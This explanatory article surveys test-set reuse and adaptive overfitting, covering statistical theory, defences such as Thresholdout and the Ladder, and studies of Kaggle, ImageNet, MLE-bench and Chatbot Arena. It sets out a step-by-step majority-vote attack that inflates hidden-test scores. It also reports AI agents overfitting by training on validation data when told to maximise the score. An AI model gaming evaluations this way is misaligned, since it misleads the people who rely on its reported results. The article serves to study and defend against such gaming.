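The statistician David Freedman simulated this procedure in 1983, using random numbers for all the data. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, keeping for the second regression only the features whose p-value in the first was below 0.25. A p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real association. The overall p-value averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as it should for pure noise. It averaged 0.011 in the second,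 low enough that many researchers would accept the result as a discovery.

About 12 or 13 of the 50 features pass the 25% threshold by chance. That many features named in advance would have explained about 12.5% of the variation in the scores. The selected features explained 31%, because the tester chose them for matching these 100 scores and then measured the match on the same scores.

Selection also makes the estimates for individual features look too certain. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated 40 observations of 20 irrelevant features and selected features with a standard procedure that adds and removes them one at a time. The 95% confidence intervals for the features it kept contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. In another simulation, one feature had a weak effect of 0.05. When the procedure kept that feature,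 it estimated the effect at 0.168 on average, because it usually kept the feature only when chance had inflated the estimate.

### A vote among random guesses

A developer can get a high score on a hidden test set without knowing anything about the task. Suppose the set contains 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a coin flip decided the correct answer to each. No system can expect to do better than 50% on fresh items of this kind. The developer proceeds as follows:

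1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and note each list's score.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored under 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

This final list scores about 69%. If the lists had also covered 1,000 items that did not count towards the scores, the vote would have got about 50% of those right.

A random list's score differs from 50% by an average of 1.26 percentage points, so after the reversals the lists are right on an average of 51.26% of the items. On any one item, an average of 205 of the 400 lists are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The vote is right when more than 200 lists are. Since the average is half a standard deviation above that threshold, the vote is right about 69% of the time.

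For k lists and n items, each list's average advantage is 1/√(2πn). The expected surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k, but the random variation in the vote grows only in proportion to √k. Dividing one by the other gives

accuracy on the reused set = Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 50% + (1/π) × √(k/n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation holds when k is well below n. Four times as many submissions therefore roughly double the false gain, and four times as many items halve it. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

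| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53% | 55% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 55% | 84% |

Picking the best list is the same mistake as reporting the worst of many topics, and its effect grows very slowly. The vote is much more misleading because it combines what the developer learned from every score.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack on machine learning competitions. Their attacker discards the lists that score under 50% instead of reversing them. In the example, discarding them would give a score of about 64%. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain still grows as √(k/n) when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, or about 3 points here, so light rounding does not prevent it.

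A developer who tries hundreds of small changes, keeps those that raise the score and combines them is unintentionally doing something similar to submitting random answers, and part of the combined gain may be false in the same way.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

The theory of adaptive data analysis studies how many such questions an analyst can answer reliably from one dataset. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) formulates the problem using statistical queries. A query assigns each possible item a value between 0 and 1, and the answer must be within a tolerance τ of the average value over the population. A system's accuracy is one such average, where an item's value is 1 if the system gets it right and 0 otherwise.

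For a single query fixed in advance, the average over n random items is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²n). For k such queries, the probability that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate bounds, 2k × e^(−2τ²n), which is called a union bound. The number of items needed therefore grows only with log k. To have every answer within 5 points with 95% probability, a tester needs about 740 items for one system, 1,940 for 400 systems and 3,500 for a million.

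By the same formula, with 1,000 items, the scores of 401 fixed submissions would all be within 7 points of their true values with 95% probability. Yet the vote's score was off by 19 points.

The union bound covers a set of submissions that someone could have written down before seeing any scores. The 400 random lists meet this condition, but the vote does not, because a different test set would have led to different reversals and therefore a different vote. To cover the vote, the sum has to include every vote the procedure might have produced. The vote depends on whether each list scored under 50%, so there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Including them all widens the margin from 7 points to 37. This guarantee is weak but correct, and the margin grows roughly as √(k/n), like the gain from the attack.

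### Counting what the scores reveal

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalize this argument into the description-length bound. Suppose the information a developer has received from the test set could have taken at most M different values, and that for each fixed value, the developer's next result would be misleading with probability at most β. Then the probability of a misleading result is at most M × β, even though the developer used that information to choose the next step.

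With b bits of information, M is 2ᵇ, so each extra bit doubles the bound. At a tolerance of 5 points, offsetting that doubling takes about 139 more test items. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, while an exact score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values and so reveals up to about ten bits.

A developer learns much less about the holdout set from answers that are nearly always the same. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no checks, such as whether a system does much worse on the holdout set than in training. It stops after a set number of "yes" answers, or alarms. If a developer runs 1,000 checks and at most 5 raise an alarm, the answers carry at most about 43 bits of information. The developer then needs about 6,000 extra items, compared with 139,000 if any number of checks could raise an alarm.

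Another approach limits how much any single item can affect the answers. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one item in the dataset changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. Researchers developed this definition so that analysts could study a database without learning much about any one person in it. In testing, the same protection applies to test items, and a developer who learns almost nothing about individual items cannot fit a system to them.

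Two properties make the definition useful here. Anything a developer works out from private answers is itself private, so the test's host does not need to know how the developer chooses the next version. The privacy losses from successive answers also add up predictably, even when each query depends on earlier answers.

A host can make answers private by adding random noise. Replacing one item changes an average over n items by at most 1/n, so noise of about 1/(nε) is enough for ε-privacy. Over m answers, the total privacy loss is roughly ε√m. To keep this loss near τ, the host must set ε to about τ/√m, and it then needs about √m/τ² items to keep the noise below τ. Dwork and colleagues prove a somewhat larger bound that also grows as √m, apart from logarithmic factors.

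Reporting less accurate scores can help keep a hidden test set reliable. In the voting example, suppose the host adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score. The true scores of the random lists differ from 50% by much less than that, so the noise determines most of the reversals, and the vote gets only about 56% right instead of 69%. The noise also makes an honest developer's scores less precise.

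Max-information combines the two approaches. It measures, in bits, the largest factor by which seeing an algorithm's output can raise the probability of any particular dataset. If the max-information is b bits, a misleading result that would have probability β on independent data has probability at most 2ᵇ × β. With ten bits, a one-in-a-million chance of such a result can rise to at most about one in a thousand. Dwork and colleagues prove that algorithms with short outputs and differentially private algorithms both have limited max-information, under a version of the definition that allows a small extra chance of error. The bits from successive steps add up, so one guarantee can cover an analysis that uses both kinds of algorithm.

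The table compares how the required number of items grows with the number of queries, m, at a fixed tolerance.

| Queries | Answers | Items needed grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Plain averages | log m |
| Adaptive | Plain averages | m |
| Adaptive | Averages with added noise | √m, times a power of log m |
| Adaptive | A slow algorithm that coordinates its answers | a power of log m |

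The last method is impractical for most data. Its running time grows with the number of possible data points, which is 2ᵈ for items described by d yes-or-no attributes, and the number of items it needs also grows with d. Moritz Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke showed that this slowness is unavoidable in general because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries from n items. Adding noise already reaches that limit, apart from logarithmic factors. The proofs assume an adversary who knows the true distribution and picks queries to make the answers inaccurate, so they don't show that an ordinary developer would run into the limit.

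### Thresholdout

A developer usually needs the holdout set only to find out whether results on the training data are misleading. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout method of Dwork and colleagues, takes advantage of this. The developer can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. The host sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

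1. Calculate the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, draw new noise for the threshold, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering once the budget reaches zero.

If a system scores 72% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the developer will usually see 72% and learn only that the two scores are close. If it scores 90% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the developer sees roughly 70% and the budget falls by one.

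If the holdout set is large enough, then with high probability every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget B runs out. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with √B. A developer can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) puts the limit on questions that reveal overfitting at roughly the square of the number of holdout items. He argues that trying to restrict what analysts do is bound to fail, so tools should make the way they already work safer.

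The proven guarantee requires far more data than most real test sets contain. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 70 million holdout items, while using a fresh set for every query would take only about 2 million in total. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for their own experiment.

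That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier. With ordinary use of the holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check individual attributes, but those checks helped determine which attributes went into the classifier.

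With Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, which was the method's threshold. When 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the experiment covered only one kind of analyst and one kind of artificial data.

### The Ladder

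In a machine learning competition, the public leaderboard needs to show only the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, gives participants little else. The host chooses a step size η, such as 1 point, and the algorithm handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden set.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, publish the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
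3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

If the best published error rate is 30%, a submission with an error rate of 29.4% leaves it at 30%, while one with 28.7% changes it to 29%. The participant with 29.4% can't tell whether the submission was slightly better than the record or much worse.

An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. A complete record of the competition therefore needs only the time and value of each improvement, which takes roughly (1/η) × log₂(k/η) bits for k submissions. The description-length bound then gives an error of about √(log k/(ηn)), ignoring smaller terms, and the step size adds up to η. Setting η to (log k/n)^(1/3) makes the two about equal, and the Ladder's total error is then of that order. A leaderboard that publishes every score can be off by about √(k/n), which is far worse when there are many submissions.

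For small test sets, this guarantee is also weak. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, it allows an error of about 35 points even at the best step size. But the Ladder does much better against the voting attack. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 scored labels and let the attacker combine only the lists that set a new record, since the Ladder reveals nothing useful about the rest. The Ladder's score was off by no more than expected from picking the best of many random lists. Among 400 random lists, only about 7 would beat all the earlier ones, even if the Ladder required no minimum improvement.

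The experiment used a version that sets the step size automatically, requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on the platform Kaggle. The rankings barely changed, so this protection would have had little downside for the participants.

The guarantee applies to each participant separately, so a participant with several accounts can get more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required test set grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

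Blum and Hardt suggest that their Ladder algorithm may also explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. Researchers who respond only when a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the algorithm's rule. This would fit with other evidence: *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions.

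### When there are several ways to be best

The Ladder assumes a single ranking, but language models are compared on many criteria, such as mathematics, coding, safety and cost. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard whose users can weight the criteria however they like. For each requested weighting, the leaderboard reports only the best score so far.

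Suppose three systems are tested in turn on two criteria. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The second system beats the first when both criteria count equally, and the third beats both when only the second criterion counts. Each new system therefore has the lowest error so far under some weighting, although no system is better than another on both criteria.

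An attacker learns a score whenever a submission sets a record. The number of submissions that can each set a record by a clear margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once there are enough criteria for every submission to set a record, the Ladder's restriction no longer limits what the attacker learns.

Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the test set needs to grow as √k, as it does for adaptive queries in general. This holds even if the leaderboard names the approximate winner without giving its score. It also applies to leaderboards that publish each system's score on every task, since users can calculate any weighted ranking from those scores.

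Limiting the available rankings helps. If users can rank systems on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows linearly with the number of criteria instead of exponentially, but users can't compare systems on a particular combination of criteria they care about.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that decides which of two existing models answers each prompt. Allouah and Duchi submitted routers that chose at random, then combined the successful ones by majority vote. Because the two models' answers already had scores, the researchers could evaluate thousands of routers without running either model again.

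They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only when it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's scores on all the tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A final router was a false winner if it ranked first among the original models on the reused items but not on held-out ones. The table shows how often this happened in 250 trials, and the 90th percentile of the gap, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on held-out items.

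| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 95% | 49% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. Pareto feedback was worse on every benchmark, but scalar feedback also produced false winners in more than half of the trials on three benchmarks. Unlike the Ladder, the scalar leaderboard did not require a minimum improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8% with scalar feedback but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but they can hide real improvements.

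These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development has the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on new test items.

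## How much test-set reuse distorts results in practice

A deliberate attack can make a reused test set almost worthless, but most developers are trying to build a better system rather than extract the test answers. Researchers have measured how much ordinary reuse distorts results, mainly by testing existing models on items that nobody had used during development. They have usually found much less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

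### New photographs for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers against the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions.

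All the models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + luck in drawing the new images

Luck is too small to explain the drop, because a score on 10,000 new ImageNet images has a margin of error of at most 1 point. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared newer, higher-scoring models with older ones. The newer models come from longer tuning on the old images, so if overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most.

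The models with the highest original scores lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new test set was about 1.69 times its accuracy on the original one, minus 72.7 percentage points. A model that scored 90% on the original images scores about 79% on the new ones, while a model that scored 95% scores about 88%, so a 5-point gain on the original test becomes a gain of more than 8 points on the new one. On ImageNet, each point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. Model rankings hardly changed on either benchmark.

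Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies almost matched those on the original ImageNet test set. This is good evidence that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out some overfitting. A harder test tends to widen the accuracy gaps between strong models, which could hide a small amount of overfitting by the newest ones.

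### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the organisers have two test sets from the same source. Participants see their scores on one set throughout the competition, and the organisers use the other only for the final ranking. Any systematic difference between the two scores must come from the way participants used the first set.

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting, because the two scores often differed significantly. The 2019 meta-analysis of Kaggle competitions mentioned above, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, found little overfitting. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) summarises the meta-analysis as finding no significant adaptive overfitting in classification competitions.

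Individual participants can still overfit. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it judges agents against the final ones.

### Why ordinary reuse does less harm

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves tighter limits on overfitting when the models' predictions mostly agree. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate and a test has 10,000 items. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one is right on 32% of the items, and the difference between their scores typically varies by 0.57 points by chance. If exactly one is right on only 5% of the items, the variation falls to 0.22 points. The random answer lists in the voting attack disagreed on half of the items, which gave the attacker much more chance variation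 to exploit.

Having many possible answers also reduces overfitting from test-set reuse. If a yes-or-no answer is probably wrong, the other answer is probably right, but ruling out one of 1,000 ImageNet labels leaves 999. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) develops this argument in theory and with simulated attacks.

People may also not behave like the adversary in the proofs. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt modelled "natural analysts", who give more weight to recent results or stay close to their starting point. For example, an analyst who has mostly forgotten the first 300 scores cannot combine them all in a vote.

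Successful strategies may also be simple to describe. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposes measuring the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild a model, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned from the test set. If the final method is a standard architecture with a few settings, it can contain little information from the test scores, even if the researcher saw thousands of them. The description-length bound then implies that the result should be similar on new items.

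### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this last explanation with AI agents. Unlike a human researcher, a fresh agent remembers nothing of earlier experiments. The agents were copies of Claude Opus, working on eight datasets that included census records, film reviews, photographs and language modelling. For each dataset, the researchers kept back a validation set, which the agents could use repeatedly, and a holdout set, which they could not. The experiment had three steps:

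1. An "explorer" edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, up to several hundred times.
2. Each time the score reaches a new best, a "compressor" reads the explorer's notes and describes the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A fresh "reproducer" receives only that description and the training data, and trains its own model.

A short description has little room for quirks of the validation items, so the reproducer should lose any improvement that depended on them. One description for CIFAR-10 specified a small standard network, its layer sizes, and a few training settings. Given a 32-token description, the reproducer matched the explorer's validation result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the description left out too much. Without a description, the reproducer reached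 only about the level of the explorer's first attempt.

The explorers' validation and holdout scores also stayed close on all eight datasets. Two of the datasets have yes-or-no answers, so having many classes can't fully explain the lack of overfitting.

With a 5% tolerance, a reproducer that scores 90% still passes when the explorer scores 94%, so the test could miss overfitting of a few points. The formal guarantee for a 32-token description is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 20 points, because it allows for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

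On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the holdout comparison also cannot detect overfitting by the whole field, because the validation and holdout images both came from the standard test images. Claude has presumably learned from the literature which methods score well on those images. If the field had overfitted to them, both scores would be too high, and the gap between them would not show it. The experiment therefore measures only the overfitting that the agents added through their own reuse.

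In a second experiment, the explorers learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets they did as well as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better, so they apparently didn't need to know how much each change helped.

One-bit feedback also gives a much stronger guarantee. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation items, allowing for all of these widens the margin from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 points at the seventh. A sharper calculation for the five classification datasets gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

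### When the agents could read the answers

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their "sole objective" was to maximise validation performance and let them read the validation items and answers. On some datasets, they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

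The agents achieved this by training on the validation data, which is more direct than learning from scores. Because the agents' instructions and their access to the data changed together, the experiment doesn't show what the instructions would have done alone. But none of the methods the agents used would have worked without the data.

The reproducers could not repeat these false gains. With 128-token descriptions, they fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A developer with no fresh test items could therefore treat a failure to reproduce a result from a short description as a warning sign, at least for overfitting this severe.

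### The missing medals on MLE-bench

Other evidence from AI agents looks less reassuring. An agent on MLE-bench typically tries many solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. In earlier experiments, Toledo and colleagues found that submitting the solution with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This comparison is only diagnostic. *Pro² Agent* (2026) notes that the official leaderboard excludes submissions that used test-set feedback.

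The gap overstates the damage from overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors solutions that were lucky on the test set. If an agent has ten equally good solutions and each test score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best test score will be about 1.5 points above the solutions' true score. An agent that chose by validation score would miss out on these points even if it had never reused the validation data.

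*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examined other problems with the earlier set-up, in which agents measured their own progress and often used a different random split of the data for each solution. A mediocre solution could win because its split was easy, and a programming error could produce a perfect validation score. In either case, the agent would then build on the wrong solution.

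Hambardzumyan and colleagues stopped letting the agents score their own solutions. They set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission, hid both sets of labels from the agents, and used the same splits for every solution. They compared this setup with self-scoring on 30 competitions, measuring where each agent would have finished on a scale from 0 (last) to 100 (first).

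| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agents that scored themselves stopped improving, while the others kept improving. This shows that the evaluation procedure matters a lot, but several parts of it changed at once.

A narrower comparison, between choosing the final submission with the 10% of items that guided the search and choosing it with the unused 10%, gives better evidence about overfitting. If the search had overfitted, the first method should have worked much worse. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising data. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

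The two explanations overlap. An agent that keeps a solution because its split was easy has still selected on luck, and that solution's score will still fall on new data. But this kind of noise is easier to fix, by testing every solution on the same items. An easy set then raises all the scores together, so much of the luck cancels out when the solutions are compared.

### Tuning every model on the test set

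Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings, such as its learning rate, by looking at test results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of doing so. They trained 36,000 models across eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set.

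The table shows how much tuning on the test set raised each architecture's average test accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns show how many of the eight architectures moved ahead of a better one in the ranking as a result.

| Benchmark | Increase in accuracy | Overtook when only one was test-tuned | Overtook when all were test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
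| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

When every architecture was tuned on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts and the rankings barely changed. The two exceptions involved architectures that were too close to tell apart. When only one architecture at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 moved above another in the rankings. Fregonara and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to compare test-tuned models with one another if researchers disclose the tuning, but unfair to compare them with models tuned on validation data.

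For 35 of the 40 architectures, the average increase was also smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The increase still matters because tuning on the test set always pushes the score up. Averaging over more runs evens out variation that can go in either direction, but it doesn't remove this error.

Equal treatment also has to include an equal number of trials. If the scores of equally good settings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 3 will be about 0.8 points too high and the best of 30 about 2 points too high. A team that runs 30 trials instead of 3 would gain more than a point from this alone. Fregonara and colleagues gave every architecture 30 trials.

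Their main limitation is that they chose the 30 combinations at random, without using earlier results to pick later ones. They warn that adaptive methods could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyzed automated tuning runs, looking for cases where tuning chose settings that did worse on new data than an earlier choice. It found none in about 60% of runs. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, most of the other cases were mild, but in some the tuned settings did worse than the defaults.

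### Tuned prompts

Developers tune prompts by trying many instructions and worked examples and keeping the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting exaggeration of performance a winner's curse and proposes a reporting method, SIREN, to avoid it.

SIREN starts after tuning, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the tuning program did not use. It splits the pool in half at random. One half determines how much weight each prompt gets and the other half supplies the scores, so no item affects both within the same split. SIREN repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. It also gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the weights, without rerunning the tuning.

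Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using 11 models, four tuning budgets and two tuning methods (random search and DSPy, a program that optimises prompts). The table compares three ways of reporting the result. Each number is the average difference, in percentage points, from a reference value that Zhang and colleagues computed from many more splits.

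| Subject and tuning method | Best prompt, scored on the items used to pick it | Best prompt, scored on held-out items | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the largest figure in the first column, 3 points, comes from comparing the best prompt with a reference value based on SIREN's weighted mix of prompts, rather than from bias. The weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The best prompt should therefore beat the mix even on new items, and the second column confirms that it does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule.

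The exaggeration from reusing items is closer to the gap between the first two columns, which is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. Even this gap may be slightly too high, because the held-out method picks its prompt using only half the pool.

An error of this size can still change a decision when tuning makes little difference. For mathematics with random search, the best prompt's score on the reused items correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN. "Correctly" again refers to the weighted mix. A developer who plans to use only the best prompt should choose that prompt using one set of items and score it on another.

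### Choosing which model to publish

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, uses visitors' votes instead of a fixed test set. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers could still distort the ranking by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

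Publishing the best of several scores biases the result upward, as does reporting the worst of 20 topics. The dispute is mostly about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on Singh and colleagues' arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

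Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of them and develops competing models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit the noise by publishing the higher score. With margins of about ±20 points, as in this test, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head votes.

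Luck therefore explains gains of perhaps 10 to 20 points, and new votes gradually remove them. Larger gains require real differences between the versions. For example, two different versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good if the Arena helps developers find their best model.

The chosen version may not be better outside the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so this result does not measure a gain on the Arena itself. But if a developer does tailor a model to Arena visitors, new votes will not correct the score, because those visitors do prefer the model.

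LMArena also says that any developer may test several versions, and that it publishes scores only for models that become publicly available. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier version of this reply did not address the cherry-picking. He argued that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how well they are doing overall. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it will label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This deals with lucky scores, but outsiders still won't see the versions that did badly.

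### Where the reassurance applies

The reassuring results mostly come from settings in which developers could see only overall scores, made broad changes to their methods, and competed with others doing the same. Under those conditions, a reused test set usually ranks models in roughly the right order, though the order of models with similar scores remains uncertain.

Scores are less reliable than rankings. Suppose a company will release a system only if it fails less than 2% of the items on a 1,000-item safety test. It tries ten versions, all with a true failure rate of 2.5%. If chance affects each version's result independently, the best will show a failure rate of about 1.8% and pass. If every company's results had a similar error, the ranking would stay the same, but each company would be releasing a system that should have failed.

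The number of attempts matters too. Bertran and colleagues' explorers made as many as several hundred attempts, while the deliberate attacks by Allouah and Duchi used thousands. An automated research system that makes thousands of small changes and combines the ones that helped falls somewhere between these two cases, and existing studies provide little evidence about it.

More detailed feedback weakens the reassurance further. Kaggle participants see a score, but a safety team often reads the prompts its system failed and adds similar examples to the training data. The system may then improve much more on those prompts than on new ones, even if nobody intends to cheat. In the closest experiment here, Bertran and colleagues' agents could read the validation items and did overfit, although they had also been told to maximise the score.
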